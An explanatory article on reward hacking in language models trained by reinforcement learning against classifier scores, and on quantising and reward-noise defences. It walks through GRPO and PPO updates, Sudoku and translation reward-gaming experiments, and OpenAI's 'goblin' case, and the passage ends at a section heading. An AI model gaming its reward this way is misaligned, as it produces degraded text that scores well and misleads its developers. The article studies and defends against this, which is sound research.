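# Defences against reward exploitation in text generators trained on learned classifiers

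## How is a text generator trained on a classifier's scores?

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write text that a second model scores highly. The second model is usually a classifier, which takes a text and returns a number, such as the probability that a film review is positive or an estimate of how much a person would like an answer. The language model being trained is the generator, which reinforcement-learning papers call the policy. It writes many texts, the classifier scores them, and each round of training makes the generator more likely to write texts like those that scored highly. Developers use this method to control the sentiment of generated text and to reduce toxic language. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

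The classifier's score is only a proxy for the quality people want, and a generator can learn to raise the score without improving the text, which researchers call reward hacking, or exploitation. Two defences change the score after the classifier produces it and before it is used to update the generator. Quantising replaces the exact score with one of a few levels, and reward noise adds a random amount to the score. Their effects therefore depend on how the rest of the training loop uses the score.

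### Why a classifier gives the reward

People read too slowly to score every text a generator produces during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on two million sampled texts per run, too many to pay people to label. They collected 5,000 human comparisons for a style task and 60,000 for summarisation, trained a model to predict the human choices, and used that model to score the rest.

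Although a classifier is itself a neural network, we can't directly calculate which change in the generator's weights would raise its score, because the generator's text is sampled. The generator outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a random draw picks one. A tiny change to the probabilities nearly always leaves the drawn token the same and occasionally swaps it for a different one, so the score has no gradient (slope) linking it to the weights. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for using reinforcement learning against toxicity, because a detector scores the finished text and that score can't be differentiated through the tokens.

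Two sorts of model commonly supply the reward. An attribute classifier learns from texts with labels such as "positive" or "toxic", and its score is typically the probability of the label. A preference reward model learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two or more answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a judge prefers text *i* to text *j* at

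$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the *r*'s are the two scores. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preference and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps carry information: adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a preference score of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

The choice between them can matter a good deal. Ziegler and colleagues trained one generator for positive sentiment on a classifier of Amazon reviews, and another on a reward model fitted to their 5,000 comparisons. Human raters preferred the second generator's text 77% to 23%. The test somewhat favoured the second generator, since the raters came from the same labelling company that had supplied the training comparisons. Still, what passes for a positive product review evidently differs from what people mean by a positive continuation of a story. Both kinds of model count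 as reward classifiers in what follows, because both give the generator a number.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "The hotel was" and the target is positive sentiment. The generator samples four continuations and the classifier scores each one.

| Continuation | Raw score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a delight from start to finish. | 0.9 | +1.34 | much more likely |
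| clean and close to the station. | 0.7 | +0.45 | slightly more likely |
| full, so we drove on. | 0.5 | −0.45 | slightly less likely |
| cold, and the lift had broken. | 0.3 | −1.34 | much less likely |

The advantage is how far a text's reward lies above or below a baseline, here the average of the four scores, with a rescaling explained below. The policy gradient turns advantages into changes in the generator's weights:

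$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The left side is the direction in which to move the weights θ so that the expected reward *J* rises fastest. On the right, π is the probability that the generator gives to token *y*<sub>t</sub> after the prompt *x* and the tokens already written. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in weight space that makes that token more likely there. The advantage *A*<sub>t</sub> multiplies this gradient. Its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. The expectation is an average over prompts and sampled texts, estimated in practice from the current batch.

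The formula avoids the need for the missing slope. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible texts, of each text's probability times its score. Changing the generator's weights changes the probabilities but not the score of any given text, so the derivative applies only to the probabilities and the score remains as a multiplier. This is also why the score can be quantised. A score cut into steps is flat almost everywhere, so a method that needed its slope couldn't use it, but a multiplier can be any number, including a coarse or random one.

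Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Lambert explains, and makes estimates of it much less erratic. The generator's probabilities must sum to one, so adding the same amount to every text's score has no effect on average, though it does in a small batch. With the raw scores above as multipliers, even the text about the broken lift would become more likely whenever the generator sampled it, and the generator would shift towards the better texts only over many draws.

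Two algorithms dominate current practice. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) applies the policy gradient with a brake: once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the desired direction since the batch was sampled, further steps on that batch stop pushing it. PPO usually takes its baseline from a second trained network, often about as large as the generator. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the brake and drops the second network. It samples a group of *G* answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

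$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The table uses this formula. The mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the top text, which scores 0.3 above the mean, gets an advantage of 0.3 / 0.224, or +1.34. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and gave every token of an answer that answer's advantage.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it discards the absolute size of the differences within a group. If the four scores had been 0.609, 0.607, 0.605 and 0.603, the advantages would have been exactly the same. Four texts with nearly equal scores therefore produce as strong an update as four with widely separated scores. Lambert notes that this biases training towards prompts whose answers score nearly alike, and describes a variant that omits the division.

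### One reward per text or one per token

In the hotel example, a single score covers the whole continuation, as is normal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes the typical reward as zero at every token except the last, which receives the score. The reward therefore gives the generator no direct information about which words earned the score.

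Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, score each token separately. Their method, TOLE, is also the one that quantises rewards and then adds noise. It runs the attribute classifier on the unfinished text before and after each new token and uses the change:

$$r(y_{i+1}, y_{\le i}) = f\big(P(c \mid y_{\le i+1}) - P(c \mid y_{\le i})\big)$$

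*c* is the target attribute and *f* is again the logistic function σ. In "The room was small but spotless", if the probability of "positive" drops from 0.5 to 0.3 at "small", that token gets a reward of σ(−0.2), about 0.45. If the probability then rises from 0.3 to 0.8 at "spotless", that token gets σ(0.5), about 0.62. A probability can change by at most 1 in either direction, so before any quantising or noise, all token rewards lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Because these rewards are all positive and TOLE's published update multiplies by the reward without subtracting a baseline, the update relies on the averaging described above to separate good tokens from bad.

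Fragments differ from the complete sentences on which an ordinary classifier is trained. Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers still did about as well as ones trained specially on partial texts.

### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

Most training set-ups add one or two terms that have nothing to do with the classifier. The KL penalty charges the generator for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

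$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where ρ is the reference model and β sets the price. A text that the trained generator produces a hundred times as readily as the reference model did costs 4.6β. Averaged over the generator's own samples, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and hence the name.

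Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which a sentiment score does not reward, to keep the generator in the region where the classifier's scores are still valid, and to preserve some variety. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, and *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient β to 0.04. Lambert reports that many recent pipelines for training reasoning, where a program can often check the answer, switch the penalty off. Researchers disagree about how much it protects against exploitation.

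The entropy bonus rewards the generator for keeping its options open. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities for the next token are spread:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s) \log \pi(v \mid s)$$

with the sum running over every token *v* in the vocabulary and *s* standing for the text so far. It is zero when one token is certain, and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible. The bonus makes no reference to any earlier model, so it would happily pay for variety of a kind the original generator never produced, gibberish included. TOLE uses both terms. Whether the bonus earns its place in language-model training is unsettled: Yang and colleagues cite strong results with it and without it.

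### How researchers measure the result

The main measure in work on attribute classifiers is attribute accuracy, the percentage of generated texts that a classifier assigns to the intended attribute. The result depends on which classifier is used. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes an attempt to recompute published figures in which the original paper and its evaluation script specified different toxicity classifiers. The team ran both and kept the one whose results were closer to the original figures.

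Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. It measures how poorly, on average, a separate language model predicts each token of the generated text. That model is often one of the larger versions of GPT-2. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. In the sentiment experiments of Lu and colleagues, plain GPT-2 text had a perplexity of 11.4, and text from their own method, Quark, had a perplexity of 14.5. An older method that steers the generator's output during generation reached 142, which usually means broken sentences. Lower perplexity is better only up to a point, because text that keeps repeating one phrase is also very easy to predict.

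Dist-n guards against that. It counts the distinct *n*-word sequences in a text and divides by the text's length. "Very very very good" has four words and two distinct word pairs, so its dist-2 is 0.5. Definitions vary, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. *KEST* (2023), for example, takes the percentage of sequences that are distinct and combines the values for one to four words into a single mean. Dist-n also mostly measures repetition within a text, so a generator that wrote the same sentence for every prompt could still score well if that sentence had little repetition.

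Human rating is the most direct measure and the most expensive. Lu and colleagues showed raters pairs of texts and asked which was less toxic, which was more fluent and which fitted the prompt better. But people disagree about which text is best. When Ziegler and colleagues each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time.

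Under all these measures, a gain counts only if something other than the reward classifier has measured it. Training is designed to raise that classifier's score, so a high score shows that the optimisation ran, but we learn little about the text from it.

In *Quark*, Lu and colleagues used Perspective API, a scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, both as the toxicity reward and to grade the results. On the main test set, Quark's average worst-case toxicity was 0.196, against 0.218 for PPO. Human raters saw no difference on the same test, judging Quark's text less toxic in 12% of pairs and PPO's in 12%. On a second set of prompts, from creative writing, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO's in 8%. The human ratings therefore supported Quark's lead only on the creative-writing prompts, which Perspective's scores alone could not have shown.

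One remedy is to evaluate with a second classifier. *ControlNet++* (2024), on image generation, describes a policy of rewarding with a weaker model and evaluating with a stronger one, though for some tasks no second model could be found and one model did both. Another remedy is to define the true score within the experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold" reward model stands in for the human, and a "proxy" model trained on its judgements supplies the reward, so the experimenters can measure the true score at every stage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The drawback of this design is that the true score comes from a model rather than from people.

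The classifier used for evaluation may be only partly independent of the one that gives the reward. Li and colleagues used different classifiers for the two roles when they tested sentiment, but trained the reward classifier on SST-5 and evaluated with one trained on SST-2. These datasets are two labellings of the same collection of film-review sentences, so the two models may well share mistakes. For toxicity, they trained the reward classifier on data from a public competition and evaluated with Perspective. Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, also ran that competition, so the two models share much of the same definition of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe this circularity in the wider field, where researchers used Perspective both to label training data and to evaluate the models trained on it, so a model that shared Perspective's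 mistakes scored well. An evaluation classifier can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to shared training data. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that the standard classifier for one benchmark falls back on a default answer when the text is badly degraded, and adds ratings from a large language model as a check.

Toxicity results are also hard to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of one benchmark that cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score new text with the tool used for most of the published figures.

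## How does the generator come to exploit the classifier?

A generator can learn to write badly from a classifier that labels nearly every test text correctly. Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, meaning labelled texts that they set aside from the same source as its training data. High accuracy on this data shows that the classifier is reliable on similar texts. But reinforcement learning changes the kind of text the generator produces, because it favours whatever the classifier scores highly, including texts that the classifier gets wrong.

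### Why held-out accuracy is a poor guide

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as distribution shift, a mismatch between the texts a model learned from and the texts it later has to score. The reward model learns from answers that the generator wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the generator, its answers become less like these, and the reward model becomes less accurate while its scores keep rising. Collecting more early answers doesn't solve this. If the reward model can't reproduce human judgement perfectly, fitting it to early answers pushes its errors towards texts that the early generator rarely wrote.

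To correct for the shift, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current generator was likely to write. On a summarisation task, a separate gold model scored the generator's summary above the reference summary 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% with ordinary PPO. Part of that gain came from moving the reference model of the KL penalty along with the generator, which the method also does. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference model alone raised the figure from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

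Benchmarks for reward models have a similar weakness. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy on other models' texts can mislead, because reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the generator's own texts. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train the generator extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the generator is likely to write.

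In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same generator with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the generator averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised that average only to 54.5, while one with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Yet when these two reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers from the generator, without training it, the higher-scoring one did better, 56.4 to 48.0 on a different set of tests. Malik and colleagues attributed its poor training result to its having a different base model from the generator, and they did not show that exploitation was the cause. Accuracy still matters at the low end, where a reward model with a benchmark score of 6.1 lowered the generator's average to 38.0.

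### How a small bonus grows

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate how far training can multiply a favoured pattern. The generator that maximises the classifier's score minus the penalty gives each text the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where ρ is again the reference model and β the price of moving away from it. If one text scores higher than another by Δ, full training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(Δ/β).

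Suppose that one film review in a hundred contains the word "wonderful", and that the word raises the score without making the review any better. Assume the reviews are otherwise equal and the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.05. At the optimum, a score bonus of 0.1 for the word raises the share of reviews containing it from 1% to 7%, a bonus of 0.2 raises it to 36%, and a bonus of 0.3 raises it to 80%. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so these figures are limits rather than forecasts. Without a KL penalty, the generator would eventually produce only the best-scoring texts.

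### Three causes of undeserved reward

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three causes of exploitation. In noise-induced spurious correlation, annotators mislabel a group of examples in the same way, and the classifier learns to reward whatever those examples share. In naturally occurring spurious correlation, the labels are correct, but an irrelevant feature happens to accompany the good examples. In covariate shift, the training data lack some kinds of text, so training does not determine how the classifier will score them.

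Pang and colleagues began with Sudoku because in ordinary prose it is hard to plant a flaw cleanly or to be certain whether an output is good. A finished grid is a string of 81 digits. The generator receives between 36 and 80 of them and writes the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid is valid, and the experimenters can use a simple rule to check whether it actually is.

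| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's training data | Test accuracy | Average reward | Generated grids that were valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation errors | The only grids ending in 7 are 500 invalid ones labelled valid | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Natural correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a digit in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Covariate shift | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

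The 500 mislabelled grids were only 0.05% of a million examples, but they led the classifier to accept all 1,000 of the other full-length invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. Testing couldn't expose the flaw because the test grids came from the same batch and had the same false labels, so the classifier's mistakes counted as correct answers. About 85% of the generator's grids eventually ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct solutions. Pang and colleagues also trained a generator to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, and it completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Imitation tends to reproduce a flaw about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas reinforcement learning makes it much more common.

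In the natural-correlation experiment, every label was correct. The last nine cells form the bottom row, which never repeats a digit in a valid grid and nearly always does in a randomly made invalid one. Checking only that row is therefore almost enough for the classifier to pass the test. During the first 1,500 training steps, the generator wrote about 133,000 grids with no repeated digit in that row, and 92.8% of them were invalid.

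Pang and colleagues found the same thing with real annotations of Chinese-to-English translations. Their classifier predicted whether experts would have marked each token as an error, and the generator was rewarded token by token, as in TOLE. Experts had marked no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data, and during training ellipses spread to more than three quarters of the translations. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never rose above 21.0 during it. In another run the generator favoured the word "conduct" and wrote about people who "have been able to conduct attention". The researchers suspect that if one such word were banned, the generator would only switch to another, perhaps one that is harder to notice.

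The Sudoku classifier's errors illustrate covariate shift. It wrongly accepted only 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, the only final digit it had seen in training, but 659 in 1,000 ending in any other digit. A similar shift occurred in a summarisation experiment, where the reward was a classifier's estimate of whether a summary was faithful to several articles at once. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained generator's summaries had only one or two. A nearly empty summary contradicts nothing in the articles, so rating it faithful was partly justified.

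The researchers also used BLEURT, a translation metric trained on human ratings, as a reward for German-to-English translation. Very few of the rated translations were repetitive. On long passages, translations in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, compared with 42.3 for those with under 20%. The metric thus did not score repetitive translations lower, and repetition grew as training went on, even under a strong KL penalty.

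The models were small, and for the Sudoku runs Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which favours exploitation. The study shows that exploitation can happen under reasonable settings but does not estimate how often it does. The researchers expect it under PPO as well as under the simpler algorithm they used, because any method that raises the reward can find bad texts that receive high reward.

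### The goblins in ChatGPT

Large models tend to exploit subtler features than a 7 at the end of the text. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of exploitation is amplifying surface traits, such as wordiness and formatting, which are easier for the generator to produce than better reasoning. The source of such behaviour is difficult to trace. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence on flattery and agreement in chatbots is observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

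OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in whimsical metaphors. The company compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal that stood out was meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

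Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by almost the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Later training reused the model's outputs as examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

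OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI relied on a written instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The episode shows how a flawed reward signal can spread a habit through a deployed product. OpenAI's remedies did not include quantising or reward noise, so the episode did not test either.

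### Small gaps between equals and high scores for bad texts

A classifier's errors can take two forms, and quantising and noise affect them differently. A sentiment classifier might score "A warm, funny film" at 0.91 and "A wonderful, funny film" at 0.95, though most readers would call the two equally positive. The gap of 0.04 does no harm to any single review, but it rewards the generator for writing "wonderful" every time. GRPO would turn such gaps into full-sized advantages whenever all the reviews in a group were good.

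Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that these gaps don't cancel out over many samples, as random error would, because they form a pattern the generator can learn. For example, the classifier consistently gives higher scores to texts that use "wonderful". The researchers use the term "oversensitivity" for this tendency to score equally good texts differently.

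The same classifier might also give "Wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" a score of 0.99, confidently ranking a bad text above both good ones. Pang and colleagues consider such errors the fundamental problem, and their invalid grids ending in 7 are an example.

Quantising can place 0.91 and 0.95 in the same level, so the generator gains no extra reward for "wonderful", and noise can hide the 0.04 gap between them. Neither corrects the 0.99 given to the repetitive text, which still falls in the top level after quantising and keeps a high average reward under moderate noise. Li and colleagues' sentiment generator lost both accuracy and diversity when it trained on raw scores. They warn that exploitation may still occur under their own method when the scorer is too simple.

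Removing the small gaps may also prevent some of the large errors. If the classifier scores reviews slightly higher for using "wonderful", the generator learns to use the word more and more. Its reviews then become less like the classifier's training data, which makes large errors more likely. The goblin case may have developed this way, since OpenAI describes a single goblin as harmless or even charming. But OpenAI also says that creature metaphors earned particularly high rewards, and it doesn't publish the size of those rewards, so the case could equally have begun with a large error.

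In practice the two forms can overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. The two correct answers were 18 points apart, and the wrong answer scored higher than one of them.

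A small gap in reward can reflect a real difference in quality. In the Sudoku experiment with the bottom row, valid grids earned an average reward of 0.999, and invalid grids without a repeat in that row earned 0.983. This gap of 0.016 was nearly all the reward signal separating a correct grid from a plausible wrong one, and a defence that treated the two scores as equal would have removed it.

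## What does quantising the scores do?

Quantising the scores gives every text in a level the same reward, so the classifier's ranking of the texts within a level no longer affects training. How much this helps depends on where the boundaries between levels are.

### Thresholds, even steps and quantiles

The simplest form is a fixed threshold. Every text that scores above a chosen value τ gets a reward of 1, and every other text gets 0:

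$$q(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attribute classifier has a natural threshold at 0.5, where the more likely label changes. A preference reward model has no such midpoint, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. The threshold therefore has to come from the scores themselves, and Viswanathan and colleagues use the median as a simple baseline.

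Evenly spaced levels keep more of the score. Rounding to the nearest tenth, for example, turns 0.94 into 0.9 and 0.97 into 1.0. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) use nearly even levels in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They trained a generator to write convincing but wrong solutions to maths problems, which a second model then learned to avoid. Part of the generator's reward was a reward model's score, which they clipped to the range from −3.5 to 3.5 and rounded to the nearest of 11 values. These values are 1 apart in the middle of the range and 0.5 apart towards the ends. They chose them based on the distribution of scores for eight sampled answers to each training question.

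Quantiles divide the texts into groups of equal size instead of dividing the range of scores. With 1,000 sampled texts and five quantiles, the 200 highest-scoring texts form the top level, whether they score 0.6 or 0.99. Only the order of the scores matters, so the method works equally well on probabilities and preference scores.

A text's quantile depends on the scores of the other sampled texts. Suppose a text scores 0.80 early in training, when the top fifth of sampled texts starts at 0.75, so it belongs to the top level. If the generator improves until the top fifth starts at 0.90, the same score falls at least one level. The generator therefore has to keep improving on its earlier texts to earn the top reward, whereas a fixed threshold gives no guidance once every text passes it.

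The drawback is that quantiles become narrower as scores bunch together. When nearly all texts score between 0.90 and 1.00, five quantiles divide that small range, so a gap of 0.04 can separate two levels. Each level would still hold a fifth of the texts even if they were all equally good.

One way to stop the levels from moving is to compare each text with samples from the frozen reference model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define the reward as

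$$\mathcal{R}_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x)}\{\, r(x,y') \le r(x,y) \,\}$$

where ρ is the reference model. In words, it is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than the text. A text that scores above 90 of 100 reference answers gets 0.90 at the start of training and still gets 0.90 at the end. Matrenok and colleagues chose this reward because it simplifies a calculation in their training method, and they keep the full rank instead of grouping it into a few levels. Its weakness appears late in training, since a generator that outscores nearly every reference answer gets a reward close to 1 for almost everything it writes.

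### How levels change a GRPO update

Suppose a generator samples three good continuations of "The hotel was", and the classifier scores them 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90. The mean is 0.937 and the standard deviation is 0.029. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by such a small standard deviation gives advantages of +1.16, +0.12 and −1.28. Most readers would accept all three texts, yet GRPO pushes the third down almost as hard as it pushed down the text about the broken lift, which had an advantage of −1.34.

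With a threshold at 0.5, all three texts get a reward of 1. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. This prevents the generator from learning the classifier's preferences among the three texts, but it also prevents it from learning anything else from them, so the compute used to sample them is wasted.

A fourth continuation that scores 0.40 gives the group something useful to teach.

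| Raw score | Three texts, raw scores | Three texts, two levels | Four texts, raw scores | Four texts, two levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | +1.16 | 0 | +0.72 | +0.58 |
| 0.94 | +0.12 | 0 | +0.59 | +0.58 |
| 0.90 | −1.28 | 0 | +0.42 | +0.58 |
| 0.40 | | | −1.72 | −1.73 |

Quantising barely changes how strongly training discourages the poor text, but it removes the remaining differences among the good ones. Even with raw scores, those differences were already much smaller in the group of four, because the poor text increases the standard deviation. The best and worst of the good texts are 2.44 apart in the group of three and only 0.30 apart in the group of four. Small gaps therefore do the most harm when a group contains no poor texts, and such groups become more common as the generator improves.

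A badly placed boundary can make matters worse. Rounding the first three scores to the nearest tenth gives 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, because the boundary at 0.95 falls between the first two scores. The advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training reinforces the first text more strongly than it did with raw scores.

Other researchers have identified the same problem with GRPO's division. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), on image generation, calls the inflated differences an "illusory advantage" and blames them for reward hacking. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise and shows that the division magnifies the noise when the true differences within a group are small. In an experiment with a preference reward model, removing the division raised the generator's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7% to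 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on maths problems where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Removing the division is thus an alternative to quantising. It would shrink the three advantages in the example to +0.033, +0.003 and −0.037. These small advantages can still add up over many updates if the classifier always favours the same words, whereas giving the three scores the same level reduces them to zero.

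Using only two reward levels also limits how much GRPO can magnify a difference when it divides by the group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommendation systems, considers groups of eight. If the rewards are all 0 or 1 and the group contains both, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so GRPO magnifies differences in one group at most 1.51 times as much as in another. The paper contrasts this with a reward equal to the share of 40 people who named a recommended item. With that reward, in the paper's worst case, an item that one person named can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named.

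A score with many levels has a milder version of the same weakness. If the texts in a group differ by one level out of 11, GRPO updates the generator as strongly as if they differed by ten. But quantising removes differences within a level, so the smallest difference GRPO can magnify is a whole level.

### How Quark uses quantiles

Li and colleagues' TOLE, which combines quantising with noise, closely resembles an earlier method in its use of quantiles. That method is Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, which Lu and colleagues published in 2022. Quark trains the generator in a repeating cycle:

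1. The original language model writes a continuation of each training prompt. The classifier scores the continuations, and all of them go into a data pool.
2. Quark sorts the pool by score and cuts it into *K* quantiles of equal size.
3. Each quantile has its own reward token, a special symbol that Quark places in front of the prompt.
4. The generator learns to predict the texts in every quantile, given the prompt and that quantile's token.
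5. The generator then writes new continuations with the top token in front of each prompt. These join the pool, and the cycle returns to step 2.

When training is over, users keep the top token in front of every prompt. The training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{k}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}^k}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)\right]$$

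Here *k* is a quantile picked at random, 𝒟<sup>k</sup> is the set of texts in it, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is its reward token. The first term trains the generator to give those texts a high probability. The second is a KL penalty, calculated at each token over the whole vocabulary.

Unlike PPO and GRPO, Quark computes no advantages and never multiplies an update by the score. It uses the score only to choose which token goes with a text. The generator learns to imitate both the best and the worst texts, but to produce the worst only when given the token for the bottom quantile.

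The choice of token in step 5 greatly affects toxicity. Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.194 when the generator explored with the top token and 0.286 when it explored with random tokens. Exploring with the original model throughout gave 0.291.

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO on GPT-2 large, using five quantiles.

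| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one toxic text in 25, standard prompts | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| At least one toxic text in 25, creative-writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Negative continuations of positive prompts | 0.9% | 67.8% | 72.5% |
| Perplexity, standard toxicity prompts | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

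Quark did better than PPO on every measure in the table, and its text was about as diverse. But the same sentiment classifier supplied the reward and graded the texts, as Perspective had for toxicity. Human ratings gave independent support for Quark's lead on sentiment. When the target was positive, raters judged Quark's text more positive in 16% of pairs and PPO's in 6%; when it was negative, they judged Quark's more negative in 37% and PPO's in 21%. For toxicity, human ratings had supported Quark's lead only on the creative-writing prompts.

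These results don't show that quantising caused the improvement. Quark also differs from PPO in its reward tokens, its reuse of old texts and its way of calculating the KL penalty, and Lu and colleagues did not test a version with unquantised scores.

Lu and colleagues explain that Quark quantises scores instead of subtracting a baseline as PPO does, so it doesn't need PPO's second network. They did not introduce quantising as a defence against exploitation, and they warn that Quark may inherit the biases of the classifier that supplies its reward. Li and colleagues later used quantising to keep the generator from exploiting the way the classifier assigns scores.

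Lu and colleagues also varied the number of quantiles. More quantiles lowered toxicity, but they moved the generator further from the original model and made its text slightly less fluent. With three quantiles, the top token stands for the best third of the pool, and with nine, the best ninth, so it steers the generator towards higher scores. Training on the best quantile alone lowered toxicity further but sharply reduced the variety of the text. Perspective again scored both the training text and the final output, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement from extra quantiles was real and how much was exploitation.

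### Tests of quantising as a defence

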